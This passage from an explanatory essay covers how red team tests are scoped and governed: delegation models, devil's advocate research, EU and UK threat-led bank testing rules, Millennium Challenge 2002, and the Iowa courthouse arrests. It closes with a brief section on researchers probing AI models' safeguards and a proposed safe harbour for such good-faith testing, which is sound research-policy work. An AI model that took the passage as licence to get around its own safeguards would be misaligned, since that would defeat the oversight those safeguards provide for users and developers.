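In a red team test, the limit corresponds to a rule of engagement, such as a ban on attacks that would take the whole booking system offline. The rule hardly affects a tester with little bias. At a bias of 0.3, full freedom is worse than no delegation, but freedom with a limit is still much better than the sponsor deciding alone. A sponsor who suspects that testers are after attention-grabbing findings therefore has a better option than giving them a script. At a bias of 0.5, the tester always chooses the limit, which is what the sponsor would have chosen alone.

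The limit leaves the sponsor no worse off even when a spectacular attack is the best one. If *x* is 1 and the bias is 0.2, the limited tester stops 0.2 short, whereas without the limit he would have gone 0.2 too far.

### Asking for advice instead

The sponsor could also keep the choice of attack and base it on what the tester reports. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared this with delegating the choice. He found that the principal (here, the sponsor) does better to delegate unless its conflict of interest with the agent (the tester) is large relative to its own uncertainty.

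The example above helps to explain this. If the sponsor simply believed the tester, the tester would report *x* + 0.2. The sponsor would learn to discount his reports, the tester would exaggerate more, and so on. With a bias of 0.2, the most the tester can credibly convey is whether *x* lies below or above 0.1. The sponsor then picks 0.05 or 0.55, the midpoints of the two ranges. The line falls at 0.1 because a tester who finds *x* exactly there wants the sponsor to pick 0.3, which is equally far from 0.05 and 0.55. Most of what the tester knows never reaches the sponsor, so the average loss is about 0.061, against 0.040 with full delegation.

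Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This is an argument against requiring sponsors to approve every attack just because they might have chosen differently. It has little bearing on a control team's power to stop a test, because control teams also use that power to prevent harm to patients or live systems, and the model doesn't include such harm.

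A closer match is what *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls contingent delegation. The agent starts work without asking the principal, who can halt it later but does so only when the stakes are high, because halting is expensive.

### Testers who have to find out for themselves

In the classic model, the tester knows the best attack from the start, but real testers have to look for it. Aghion and Tirole let both sides choose how much effort to put into learning about the options. They also distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what happens. If a hospital manager approves attack plans she has no time to understand, she has only formal authority.

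Their model suggests that people might work harder on their own plans because nobody can discard their work, even if pride plays no part. Suppose that a sponsor works out her preferred attack half of the time, and that carrying it out gives the tester half the satisfaction of his own favourite. If she can overrule him, his research makes a difference only when she has found nothing, so finding his favourite attack is worth 0.5 to him, counting the satisfaction of carrying it out as 1. If she can't overrule him, finding it always lets him carry it out, while without it he could expect only 0.25, so finding it is worth 0.75. He therefore has 50% more to gain from finding it when she can't overrule him.

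The sponsor loses control when she delegates, so it makes sense to delegate where she knows little and to keep the decision where she knows a lot. Delegation can also make testers more open. A subordinate whose interests differ a lot from his superior's has reason to hide what he knows, since she may use it to overrule him. An independent agent doesn't have to worry about being overruled. These results come from a model, and Aghion and Tirole themselves describe the business history they cite in support, on companies such as General Motors and Du Pont, as anecdotal.

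They also discuss an exception that matters for red teams, which arises when an agent already knows of a project that suits him but harms the principal. Given full freedom, he can fall back on that project and may work less hard than he would under supervision. Their remedy is to rule it out in advance and delegate the rest. Many testers presumably have a similar fallback, such as a fake password-reset email that works nearly everywhere and teaches the client nothing new. The Chinese manager who told testers to leave out documented attacks was applying this remedy, although it works only if the forbidden attack is worthless to the sponsor.

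Ball and Gao work out the best limits for a biased agent for whom learning takes effort. For any bias up to 0.25 in the model above, the principal should forbid a band of choices around the one the agent would make before learning anything, so that staying uninformed is less attractive. At a bias of 0.2, that band is around 0.7. The upper limit should also be higher than 0.8, because the agent has more reason to investigate if he can act on what he finds. So the sponsor should forbid the routine attack that testers would choose without investigating, and allow more of the ambitious ones.

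A slightly biased agent can even be better than an unbiased one. The principal can encourage an agent to gather information by forbidding the choice he would make without it. If she would make the same choice, forbidding it hurts her too, but if a small bias makes his default differ from hers, she can forbid his and keep her own. In Ball and Gao's worked example, the ideal bias is never more than about 0.045, so the result doesn't support hiring testers who care mostly about impressing people.

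### Where the model fits badly

A red team test involves at least six decisions, but the model places every choice on a single line. A rule against spectacular attacks doesn't stop a tester from picking the wrong system or writing a careless report. A real tester also finishes with partial knowledge and can't be sure what he has missed, whereas Holmström's agent knows everything and Ball and Gao's learns either everything or nothing.

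The sponsor also has to know *b* to set the limit. If it assumes a bias of 0.2 and sets the limit at 0.8, but the tester's bias is really 0.4, the average loss is 0.088, slightly worse than if the sponsor had decided without the tester. Sponsors can guess at a tester's tastes from past reports, but they can't determine *b* from a CV, and payment rules can create a bias of their own. The model is therefore more useful for showing which kinds of rule help, and why, than for deciding how strict they should be.

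### Can a sponsor assign opposition?

A sponsor that sets the goal "show us where this plan fails" is ordering people to disagree with it. Research on group decisions casts some doubt on whether this works. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and learned that two others shared her preference for a low sum. In some groups a further member argued for a high sum, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. Both kinds of dissenter used the same arguments, which the researchers had written in advance. Afterwards participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted the thoughts and noted which were the participants' own.

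*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier comparison of devil's advocates with sincere dissenters, the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of further support for their original view. The 2001 study measured the number and quality of solutions that groups produced. It used three kinds of devil's advocate: one who the group knew held the view she had to argue, one who they knew didn't, and one whose real opinion they didn't know. Groups with a sincere dissenter did better than groups with any of the three. Since the first kind of devil's advocate believed what she was saying, the assignment alone seems to have weakened the effect of her dissent.

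In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, published in Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth says that a person who truly believes something different has "a stimulating quality" for other people's thinking, and that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that even a mistaken dissenter makes it easier for others to depart from the majority.

Other research is more favourable to assigned dissent. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task and compared a devil's advocate with dialectical inquiry, a debate between a plan and a counter-plan. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. This doesn't contradict Nemeth and colleagues, because it compares two kinds of assigned dissent with each other.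 Assigned dissent may well be better than none and still worse than genuine dissent. Short laboratory tasks also differ greatly from the work of a professional team that spends weeks on a plan and has a reputation to protect.

A tester's sincerity hardly matters in a mock attack. If she gets hold of the patient's record, the record has been exposed, whatever she thinks of the chatbot. A challenge to a plan, however, works only by influencing what the planners think. The experiments give some support to the UK Ministry of Defence's warning that a devil's advocate can leave people more confident in a bad plan. If the hospital wants to know whether the chatbot should handle cancellations at all, it could look for a receptionist who already thinks it shouldn't and let her argue in her own name, without appointing her devil's advocate.

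## How does a security test with fixed goals and free methods run?

Financial regulators have written unusually detailed rules for tests in which the sponsor fixes the goal and the testers choose the method. Under an EU law called the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), important financial firms must undergo such a test at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow. These firms include the most important banks, the biggest trading venues, and payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. An authority can excuse a firm whose risks and importance don't justify a test.

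The binding details are in the European Commission's 2025 regulation. It follows an older scheme, TIBER-EU, whose current handbook is the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). Where the two differ, the EU rules take precedence, as the ECB (2025) notes in a supervisory guide. The UK has had a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014. Its rules are in the Bank of England's implementation guide, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* (2024).

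In both schemes the testers attack live systems that customers are using, and almost nobody at the firm knows about the test. A careless tester could stop payments or leak data, so an EU test needs many approvals. The table below shows who decides what. A flag is a target the testers try to reach, and a leg-up is help for testers who are stuck.

| Step | The firm | The authority | The intelligence provider | The red team |
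|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control team | Appoints the lead and members | Approves the members | No set role | No set role |
| Critical functions | Chooses them, with its board's approval | Approves the choice | Comments, if already hired | Comments, if already hired |
| Threat intelligence | Supplies background | Approves the report | Gathers it and writes the report | Comments on the draft |
| Scenarios | Selects at least three | Comments, then approves the report containing them | Proposes them | Advises whether they are feasible |
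| Flags | Sets at least one for each system | Reviews them and approves later changes | Can suggest refinements | Plans how to reach them |
| Test plan | Approves it | Approves it | Comments | Writes it |
| Live attack | Can suspend it | Follows progress and approves changes to the plan | Supplies new intelligence on request | Chooses the route within the plan |
| Leg-ups | Provides them | Approves them | No set role | Asks for them |
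| Disclosure | Tells the defenders after the attack | Helps decide when the attack ends | Helps decide when the attack ends | Helps decide when the attack ends, then reports |
| Replay | Arranges it, and its defenders take part | May attend | No set role | Takes the defenders through the attack |
| Repairs | Plans them and carries them out | Approves the plan | No set role | Recommends repairs |

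### Choosing the target and keeping the secret

After the authority announces a test, the firm has six months to settle the test's scope. It lists its critical or important functions, meaning those whose failure would seriously harm its finances, its services or its compliance with the law. For each function, it explains why the test includes or excludes it, and names the computer systems that support the included ones. The firm has to consider how much the financial system depends on a function and whether another firm could take it over. The ECB suggests a maximum of about ten functions.

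The UK gives the firm less say than the EU does. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide*, the regulator identifies the business services to test, the firm proposes the systems behind them, and the two agree on what the testers should try to do to those systems. A UK firm therefore can't leave an embarrassing service off the list. An EU firm could try, but it would have to give the authority a reason.

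The control team prepares all this. It should be small, and its members need to be near the top of the chain through which staff report suspected attacks, so that if a security analyst spots the testers and wants to call the police, someone on the team hears in time to prevent the call. The team uses a code name for the firm so that a stray document reveals less. The authority appoints a test manager, who checks that everyone follows the rules but does not run the test and is not responsible for its outcome.

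A firm's outside red team must have a manager with at least five years of experience in this kind of work and at least two other testers with two years each. Some firms may use their own employees as testers but must bring in outsiders for every third test. The EU's significant banks must always use outside testers.

### From intelligence to flags

Next, an outside company called a threat intelligence provider works out who might attack the firm and what those attackers could learn about it. It looks for leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the firm's own, vulnerable software and careless posts by employees. It can use human sources as well as public ones. The work typically takes about four weeks. Afterwards, the firm's own intelligence staff can use the report to remove some of the exposed information, as the ECB recommends.

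The firm gives the provider an overview of the systems in scope and examples of recent attacks, because the provider has limited time and works under legal constraints. The ECB reports that firms gain more from a test when they share more relevant information, as long as an advanced attacker with more time and fewer scruples could also have obtained it.

The provider writes scenarios from this material. Each describes an attacker, a motive and a complete attack, from getting in to reaching the goal. The control team's lead selects at least three. Together, the selected scenarios must include an attack that stops a service, one that alters data and one that exposes confidential information.

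The control team also sets the flags. It writes provisional ones when it defines the scope and can change them after reading the intelligence report. It fixes these goals only before the live attack, after the testers have had a chance to comment.

### What the rules of engagement contain

The testers turn the scenarios into a test plan. This means that the people whom the rules restrict write much of the first draft, although the control team and the authority both have to approve it. By the European Commission's rules, the plan must cover at least:

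- the techniques that testers may and may not use, including ethical limits on deceiving employees;
- the attacker, motives, target systems and flags in each scenario;
- each route the testers expect to take, what it depends on, and the leg-ups they might need, with deadlines;
- a timetable for getting in, moving through the network, acting on the target and getting out;
- the people to contact, the steps for limiting damage, and any peculiarities of the firm's systems.

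Testers must never deliberately interrupt a critical function or change data in an uncontrolled way. They need authorisation to destroy equipment, touch systems outside the scope or disclose results. The ECB also forbids blackmail, threats and bribery, and wants the plan to set out how testers will protect the privacy of the people involved.

Testers may not bribe bank employees, but real criminals do, so the test omits a real method of attack. The control team can partly make up for this by giving testers an employee's login, as though they had already bribed that employee. The Bank of England has found tests that imitate malicious insiders valuable because they examine the inside of the network, where a firm may have fewer defences than at the edge.

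### The live attack and permission to depart from the plan

The live attack lasts at least 12 weeks in the EU. In the UK, the Bank of England suggests about 14 weeks in total for planning, carrying out and reviewing the attack. The testers report to the control team and the authority every week, and the ECB recommends daily contact during critical periods. The testers keep a log of everything they do.

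The ECB writes that the scenarios are "not a prescriptive playbook" and expects testers who meet an obstacle to find another way to the flag. Testers may enter through any part of the firm's own network, including parts unrelated to the functions in scope. Other departures from the plan need consent.

| What the testers want to do | Whose consent they need |
|---|---|
| Switch to another route or technique that the plan already allows | Nobody's, but they report it |
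| Change the timetable, scope, target systems or flags | The control team's lead and the authority's test managers |
| Turn one scenario into an experiment with new methods | The control team and the test manager |
| Enter a building to plant a device | The firm's formal consent, where the national scheme allows it |
| Receive a leg-up that the plan doesn't contain | The control team and the test manager |
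| Carry on in the open, together with the defenders | The control team's lead, with the authority's prior approval |

Any change to the plan needs approval, but the rules do not make clear whether an entirely new route to an existing flag counts as a change. The plan describes the expected routes in detail, yet testers are supposed to improvise, and their final report has a place for deviations from the plan. A sensible tester would raise a new route before trying it, which is easy because meetings are frequent. If the control team and the authority cannot agree on an important decision, each can take it to its own superiors.

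If the defenders notice the testers, the control team proposes a way to continue without revealing the test, and the authority has to approve the proposal. If the attack endangers data or important services, the control team's lead can suspend it. As a last resort, the testers and defenders can work together for the remaining time. In one version of this, called catch-and-release, the defenders catch the testers and then let them resume. Time spent working together still counts towards the 12 weeks.

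### Leg-ups

A leg-up is information or access that the control team gives to testers who have no other reasonable way to advance. It might be a description of a system, an employee's login or a connection to the internal network. The control team prepares likely leg-ups in advance, because creating a new account during the test could raise an alarm.

Leg-ups save time. Suppose a firm has excellent defences at the edge of its network and poor ones inside. Without help, the testers might spend 12 weeks on the outer defences and learn nothing about the inner ones. A leg-up lets them move on to the inner defences after a few weeks. The plan sets deadlines for leg-ups, so the testers don't have to admit defeat to get help.

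The ECB does not allow firms to give testers direct access to a flag or switch off security controls for them. The testers must also list every leg-up the firm gives them in their report. Otherwise a reader might think they had broken through a barrier that the firm had opened for them.

### A test of a bank's payments

In an invented example, a bank wants to test the system that sends its customers' payments. The intelligence provider describes a criminal gang that steals from banks through fraudulent transfers. The control team opens an account for the test and sets one flag. The testers must enter a one-euro payment to that account and get it to the final release screen, with two approvals showing. They may not interrupt payment processing, even for a minute.

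The test plan describes two routes, and the bank doesn't mind which one the testers choose. They could trick an employee in the payments department into giving away a password, or break into an old server that delivers the monthly payroll file to the payment system.

The testers email the employees first. The bank's filter stops all but one of the emails, and an employee reports that one. The security staff take it for ordinary fraud and delete it, so the test stays secret, but the testers have no password. In the fourth week they switch to the payroll server. They need no new consent, because the plan already includes this route and the flag is the same.

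The server gets them into the office network, but not into the separate network that handles payments. In the seventh week they reach the deadline in the plan, and the control team gives them a payment clerk's login. They can now enter the one-euro payment, but they still need a second approval. In the tenth week they find that the approval service accepts a single approval just after a restart. They could restart it themselves, but that would stop payments for several minutes.

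The testers have to stop there. They can't ask for an exception, because the EU rules forbid testers from deliberately interrupting a critical function. They record the weakness and spend the last two weeks trying to find another way to get the second approval, without success.

In the report, the flag counts as not reached. This is little reassurance to the bank, since a thief wouldn't mind stopping payments for a few minutes. Because the testers had a leg-up, the bank knows how far somebody with a clerk's login could get, but not whether the gang could have obtained that login without help.

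### Telling the defenders, replaying the attack and making repairs

Once everyone agrees that the attack is over, the control team's lead tells the defenders that it was a test. The testers have four weeks to submit their report, which lists the routes and techniques that failed as well as those that worked. The defenders then write their own report, due within ten weeks of the end of the attack. For each step of the attack, they state what they detected and include the matching log entries.

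The two sides then replay the attack together. At the bank, the testers might say that they first used the clerk's login on a Tuesday night. The defenders might find that their software raised an alarm that night and that an analyst dismissed it as false. Neither side could have learned this alone, because the testers couldn't see the alarms and the defenders didn't know which one was real.

The testers and defenders then hold a joint exercise, called purple teaming because it mixes red and blue. It can cover vulnerabilities from the test, alternative attacks, and things the testers had no chance to try. The bank could use it to restart the approval service on a copy of the payment system and check whether a single approval is enough.

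The firm's repair plan must give the underlying cause of each problem, the proposed repair, a completion date and the staff responsible. It must also describe the risk of doing nothing, which makes it harder to put off an expensive repair without explanation. The bank may find it easier to repair the approval service than to find out why an analyst closed the alarm.

Finally, the authority issues a certificate confirming that the firm carried out the test according to the rules, and authorities in other EU countries can recognise this certificate. A firm can earn it even if the testers reached every flag. The whole process can take more than a year in an EU test if the firm uses all the time allowed for preparation and follow-up. The Bank of England says CBEST takes 9 to 12 months on average.

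The Bank of England lists several ways a firm might still try to make itself look good: leaving vulnerable systems out of the scope, warning the security staff, altering the final report or putting pressure on the testers. Testers who suspect any of this must report the firm to the regulator. If testers manipulate the process, the firm must report them to CREST, their industry body. As far as his account shows, the Chinese tester whose boss hinted that the blue team should win had no outside body to turn to. In the EU, the test manager can refuse to recognise a test if there are strong signs of foul play.

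### A penetration test and a longer attack

In an ordinary penetration test, the same bank might ask a firm to examine its payment software for two weeks, with the knowledge of the staff who run it. The testers would probably report some weaknesses that the red team never saw, because a red team needs to find only one route to its goal. But they would not touch the payroll server if it was outside their scope, and they would not learn that an analyst had closed the alarm.

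A red team test doesn't replace a penetration test. The ECB calls its red team tests snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments. A bank that has never looked for missing updates and weak passwords can find many of them more cheaply with a penetration test, which leaves the red team's 12 weeks for harder problems.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also runs long attacks on government bodies without warning their defenders. Its advisory *CISA Red Team's Operations Against a Federal Civilian Executive Branch Organization Highlights the Necessity of Defense-in-Depth* (2024) describes one that began in early 2023. The team got in through an unpatched web server and took over that part of the network, but lacked the passwords to go further. It got into the agency's Windows network separately, using phishing emails, which trick people into letting an attacker in.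 It found unprotected administrator passwords there and took control. The defenders did not detect the team for about five months. Afterwards, the team worked with them to improve their detection.

CISA wanted to know how long a foreign state's hackers could stay in the network unnoticed. A test that lasts 12 weeks, the EU minimum, can't show whether they could stay unnoticed for longer, although firms can choose a longer test. The two approaches otherwise have much in common, including secrecy at the start and cooperation with the defenders at the end.

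CISA's test and the EU's may differ more in how far testers can follow a discovery. CISA's team used the tested agency's links with other government bodies to get into one of them. Testers in an EU bank who found a similar link to another company would have to stop and ask, unless that company was already part of the test. This protects companies that never agreed to be attacked, but testers can then miss how an attack could spread from one firm to another. The European Commission partly addresses this by letting several firms that share a supplier take part in one test.

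### Attackers nobody has seen yet

Scenarios that imitate known attackers may prepare a firm for past attacks but not new ones. An intelligence provider can't report a group or technique it has never heard of, and the firm may pass over a weakness because no known gang has used it. The ECB's handbook lends some support to this worry, since it tells providers to concentrate on what is realistic rather than everything that is theoretically possible.

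The ECB's main reply is an optional scenario called *scenario-X*. It can use techniques that nobody has seen but that the provider expects to appear, or combine known ones in a new way. If the firm hasn't chosen such a scenario beforehand, the testers can turn an existing scenario into one during the live attack, with the consent listed above. The ECB also tells providers and testers to mix the methods of several attackers instead of copying an old attack. Testers may improvise on the way to a flag, so they can find something new even in a scenario about a familiar gang.

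This answers only part of the objection. A firm can have at most one scenario of this kind, even if it selects five in total, and it may have none. The flags also limit what testers look for. Testers can find a new way to alter a payment, but no flag will lead them to a kind of damage the control team hasn't thought of. The rules leave most of the work of imagining new goals and methods to the provider and the control team.

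Testers still have good reason to spend most of their time imitating known attackers, because those attackers' methods continue to work. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that regulators analysing recent CBEST tests found that firms often failed to maintain strong configuration practices. An attacker hardly needs new methods to break into badly configured systems. But these tests largely imitate known attackers, so their results can't show how the same firms would do against an unknown one.

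## What goes wrong when the limits are too tight or unclear?

The testers at the invented bank lost their flag because a rule forbade them to interrupt payments. The rule did limited damage because it was in the plan from the start and readers of the report could see what it had prevented. Some real sponsors have done worse. The US military took control of its red team's decisions after the team had sunk a fleet in a war game, and the Iowa courts sent testers into a building without the county sheriff knowing about the test.

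### A fleet sunk and refloated

In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command, which worked out how the American armed services should fight together, held a war game called Millennium Challenge 2002. Congress had required it. According to its *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for fighting wars later in the decade. More than 13,500 people took part, some in linked computer simulations and some in live exercises on American bases.

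Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the red force. After an exercise in 2001, the command had told Congress that the results supported its new concepts. Van Riper complained that this was untrue and was promised that the next one would be "a free play and honest exercise", according to War on the Rocks. Shortly before it began, the head of the command, General Buck Kernan, said publicly that the opposing force could win.

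Van Riper played a general in a country resembling Iraq or Iran. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002) explains why he attacked first. The United States had announced a policy of pre-emption, its forces were already in the Gulf, and it had given him a deadline for meeting eight demands. He had tried twice to open talks, without success. He knew the Americans could intercept radio and telephone calls, so he sent his most sensitive messages by courier and had control towers signal to aircraft with lights. He gave his officers mission-type orders and wanted them to operate "out of any direct control".

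His forces fired missiles from commercial ships and from aircraft that kept radio silence. Within ten minutes they had sunk 19 American ships, including an aircraft carrier (Jones, *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*).

The group that controlled the exercise then ruled that only four ships had been sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had assessed the same attack and listed losses of both kinds. He later removed one cruiser from his list after learning that the simulation had wrongly prevented the fleet from shooting down missiles launched from the air. Van Riper says the control group had worked backwards from the smallest number of ships the American side needed to carry on.

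The original result was not entirely sound either. At a press briefing that September, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Kernan said that real ships were taking part in the live exercises and had to keep to peacetime sea lanes. The simulation moved its ships to match, so the fleet sat just off the enemy's shore instead of beyond the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because these kept attacking civilian traffic. Kernan's navy colleagues told him that they never fought that way. The limits that later hurt the red team had therefore helped it at first, which makes its ten-minute victory weaker evidence about the vulnerability of real carriers.

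### What the red team could not do

Van Riper's own report shows that several of the restrictions on him came before his win and had mundane causes, although the familiar story is that the organisers restricted him because he had won. The report lists each limit, the reason he was given and how much he thought it would affect the assessment of the new concepts. The table gives the main limits.

| What the organisers ruled out or imposed | Their reason | Effect on the assessment, in Van Riper's judgement |
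|---|---|---|
| Attacks on American forces while they deployed, in the 17 days before play began | The American side could not revise its orders in that period | Moderate |
| Significant red offensives at night, except in response to an American action | Too few staff to run the American side around the clock | Significant |
| Hiding, for the first two days, how the red general stood with his own government | The officials playing US agencies had real work to do | Significant |
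| Shooting down a transport aircraft | The computer handling the deployment had too little memory to change it | Moderate to significant |
| Chemical weapons | The act did not suit the character of the red general | Significant |
| Red decisions dictated by the exercise director, from 29 July | The simulation had to match the live events | Very significant |

The rule on night fighting changed twice in the first days of play. In its last version, red ground forces could not start a fight at night but American ones could. Later accounts sometimes present this as a rule for the whole exercise.

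The problem in the last row of the table did the most harm. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent instructions to the officer playing his chief of staff. The red side had to switch on its air-defence radars so that American forces could find and strike them, and the controllers planned to switch off whatever survived. On 5 August the American side could not gather enough force to take four disputed islands, so the controllers scripted a surrender on two of them. American intelligence also failed to find the simulated red general, so the controllers supplied his location every day until his scheduled death on 9 August.

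Van Riper gave up command of the red force because he had lost the independence he thought the game needed, but he stayed on as an adviser. He wrote in his report that the American commander no longer faced an enemy "who could win", and that it is hard to see how anyone could assess a concept with a scripted event. He was equally critical of the American side's equipment, because its ships fired 67 more of one kind of missile interceptor than the navy could have owned, even if the first batch had arrived a year early.

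### The organisers' defence

Kernan replied that an exercise checks how well troops carry out an established doctrine, but Millennium Challenge was an experiment. It had to collect data on many ideas in a fixed time while also giving live troops some training. The transport aircraft for the landings were available for only 36 hours. If the red force had contaminated the landing area with chemicals, a real commander would have waited or gone elsewhere, but Kernan could do neither.

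This is a good reason for banning chemical weapons on that day, but the reasons in Van Riper's report are different. On 29 July he heard that using nerve gas would be out of character for the general he was playing. On 1 August his staff heard that the American response would have required a higher level of secrecy than the exercise allowed. Kernan conceded that Van Riper had not known about some of the practical constraints. He also said that Van Riper "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things", which hints at a different problem, that a clever red commander can exploit the timetable of an exercise. A victory won that way is little evidence of how a real enemy would do, because a real enemy won't have the timetable.

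Kernan denied that anyone had fixed the outcome, but wished he hadn't used the words "free play". General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the exercise, saying that "the money was well spent", according to Nextgov's *Games Militaries Play; True Continuity of Operations; Double-edged Sword* (2002). Kernan put forward two of the four main concepts the command had tested and said that the others, including the one Van Riper had attacked since 2001, needed more work.

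Refloating the ships seems defensible. Micah Zenko, who has written a book on red teams, told Jones that the command had to run a very large event and that the live exercises could not have gone ahead realistically without the fleet. A sponsor who has paid for three weeks can reasonably ask what happens if the first attack fails. The scripting is harder to defend, because after 29 July the organisers were partly testing their ideas against their own script. They could have let the red team continue in the simulation while the troops practised their landings from a script, and reported the two separately. Kernan himself said he would prefer to test concepts in simulation, where one can stop, reset and rerun an event.

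For years, readers outside the military couldn't evaluate any of this. The official final report, which called the loss of the carrier group "moderately unsuccessful", came out about a decade after the war game. Van Riper's report stayed secret until 2024, when the Pentagon released part of it after an 11-year review (National Security Archive, *Rigged war game exposed US vulnerability low tech warfare*, 2024).

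This case is unusually informative because the two sides disagree more about what the exercise proved than about what happened in it. It shows how a sponsor can add a series of limits, each with a plausible reason, and end up with a test that the red team cannot win. It doesn't show how often sponsors do this. Nor does it show whether the new concepts would have failed against a free opponent, since nobody tested them against one. Ren and colleagues interviewed a Chinese tester whose boss hinted that the defenders should win, which is a cruder form of the same pressure, but he left no list of restrictions that anybody could check.

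### Weak attackers at nuclear plants

A sponsor can also make a red team too weak before the test starts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission checks the guards at commercial nuclear power plants with mock attacks. In 2003 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, published *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened*. The report found that plants had used more guards during these exercises than on a normal day. The attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and they carried rubber guns, which can't show who would have hit whom. The commission objected that the auditors had not given a balanced picture of its work.

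All these flaws favoured the defenders. If a plant with extra guards on duty stopped untrained attackers, the test showed little about its security on an ordinary night. A plant that lost under such conditions had a serious problem. So a test with tight limits can still reveal weaknesses, but passing it is little evidence of good security.

Some limits are unavoidable, because nobody can fire live ammunition around a reactor, but sponsors can often find more realistic substitutes than rubber guns. By 2006 the same auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, found that the commission was testing plants more often and using laser equipment to simulate gunfire. They also found that a lapse in protecting the attack plan might have helped the guards do better in one exercise. In 2004 the auditors had questioned the attackers' independence, because the security company that supplied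 them also guarded about half of the plants due for testing.

### Two testers in a county courthouse

Just after midnight on 11 September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn set off an alarm at the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel, Iowa, and waited for someone to respond. They worked for Coalfire, a Colorado security firm. The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, had hired the firm to test its security.

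The $75,000 contract described a physical penetration test as one that "targets your facilities/buildings/locations". It named the courthouse in Adel, another in Polk County and the Judicial Branch Building in Des Moines as places where the testers would try to collect documents, according to the Associated Press (2019). The rules of engagement allowed them to pick locks as long as they did no significant damage, according to Briefly's *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*. After the arrests, the state said it had meant to test only electronic access to court records and had not wanted anyone to force their way into a building.

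The wording makes that claim hard to accept in full, because a test of computer access does not need a list of buildings. But a law firm hired by the courts to investigate found the contract ambiguous on whether the testers could enter courthouses after business hours, as the Associated Press reported in October. The firm also criticised how the contract was managed. The testers maintain that the client had specifically asked for secret entry after hours. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*, De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) also put the number of authorised sites at five.

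A clearer contract might not have prevented the arrests, because the courthouse belonged to the county and the sheriff who protected it answered to neither the state courts nor Coalfire. The courts had wanted to keep the test secret from law enforcement to get a genuine response. The sheriff of Polk County, whose courthouse the same testers had entered two days earlier, had not heard of the test either. Iowa Legislature's *Legal Update* (2019) records the view that a sheriff's office would normally be told about such a test to avoid harm, because deputies who answer an alarm assume a crime may be under way. An EU bank's control team includes someone senior enough to hear about a suspected attack before anybody calls the police, but the sheriff's office in Adel seems to have had nobody in that role.

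The testers say six officers came to the courthouse, checked their identities and authorisation, and told them they could go. The testers stayed to talk about security, and then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and had them taken to jail. They say he did not tell the magistrate the next morning that the state had hired them, and that she later attested she would probably have released them if she had known. These claims come from one side of a lawsuit, although the testers' lawyer says video cameras recorded the friendly part of the night.

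A state trooper had also met the same testers inside the Judicial Branch Building in Des Moines, verified their authorisation and let them continue. This suggests that a state officer in a state building was more willing to accept a letter from the state courts than a county sheriff was in a county building. The officers' personalities also differed, however, so the comparison proves little about the law.

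KrebsOnSecurity reports that prosecutors charged DeMercurio and Wynn with burglary and that a court set bail at $100,000. They faced up to seven years in prison. The prosecutors later reduced the charge to trespass, then dropped it on 30 January 2020. Coalfire announced the dismissal in *Cybersecurity Testing Team Exonerated after Iowa Arrests* (2020) and accepted that the sheriff had intended to protect the county's citizens.

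The client gave its testers little support in the meantime. The chief justice of the Iowa Supreme Court apologised at a state senate hearing for authorising the tests, according to Security Today's *Justice Apologizes For Iowa Court System Authorizing Security Vulnerability Testing* (2019). The court administration apologised to the sheriffs and county boards. The testers' lawyer says the Judicial Branch "lawyered up" and kept its distance, which made his clients look guilty.

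The two men sued the county and the sheriff, who agreed on 21 January 2026, more than six years after the arrests, to pay them $600,000 (Diaz, 2026, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*). Diaz, the testers' lawyer, calls the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the courts. The courts paid nothing because state law makes them immune. The testers regard the settlement as confirmation that their work was authorised, but the case ended without a ruling on whether the state could authorise a break-in at a county building. The next firm that receives such a contract still can't be sure the state has that authority.

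Coalfire said it had carried out hundreds of similar tests around the world, including one for the same client three years earlier. An arrest like this is therefore probably rare, but it can change what sponsors allow. The chief justice issued new rules for security tests. DeMercurio and Wynn, who sell such tests and so have an interest in the matter, say that Iowa now severely restricts the kind of testing that exposed the weaknesses in its courthouses.

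### Testing an AI model without an invitation

Few people have permission to test the safeguards of commercial AI models. Testers accept a company's terms of service when they open an account, and those terms commonly forbid attempts to get around the safeguards. Researchers have to make such attempts to find out whether the safeguards work, but the company can close their accounts, which ends the research, and in principle it can sue them. American laws against computer intrusion and bypassing technical protections add to the uncertainty because they were not written with chatbot conversations in mind.

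In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) propose that companies make two promises to people who test their models in good faith and follow their rules for disclosing what they find. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue these testers, and the technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts for the testing. The second promise is harder to keep, because a researcher testing whether a model will help with a poison looks much like someone who intends to use one. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal.

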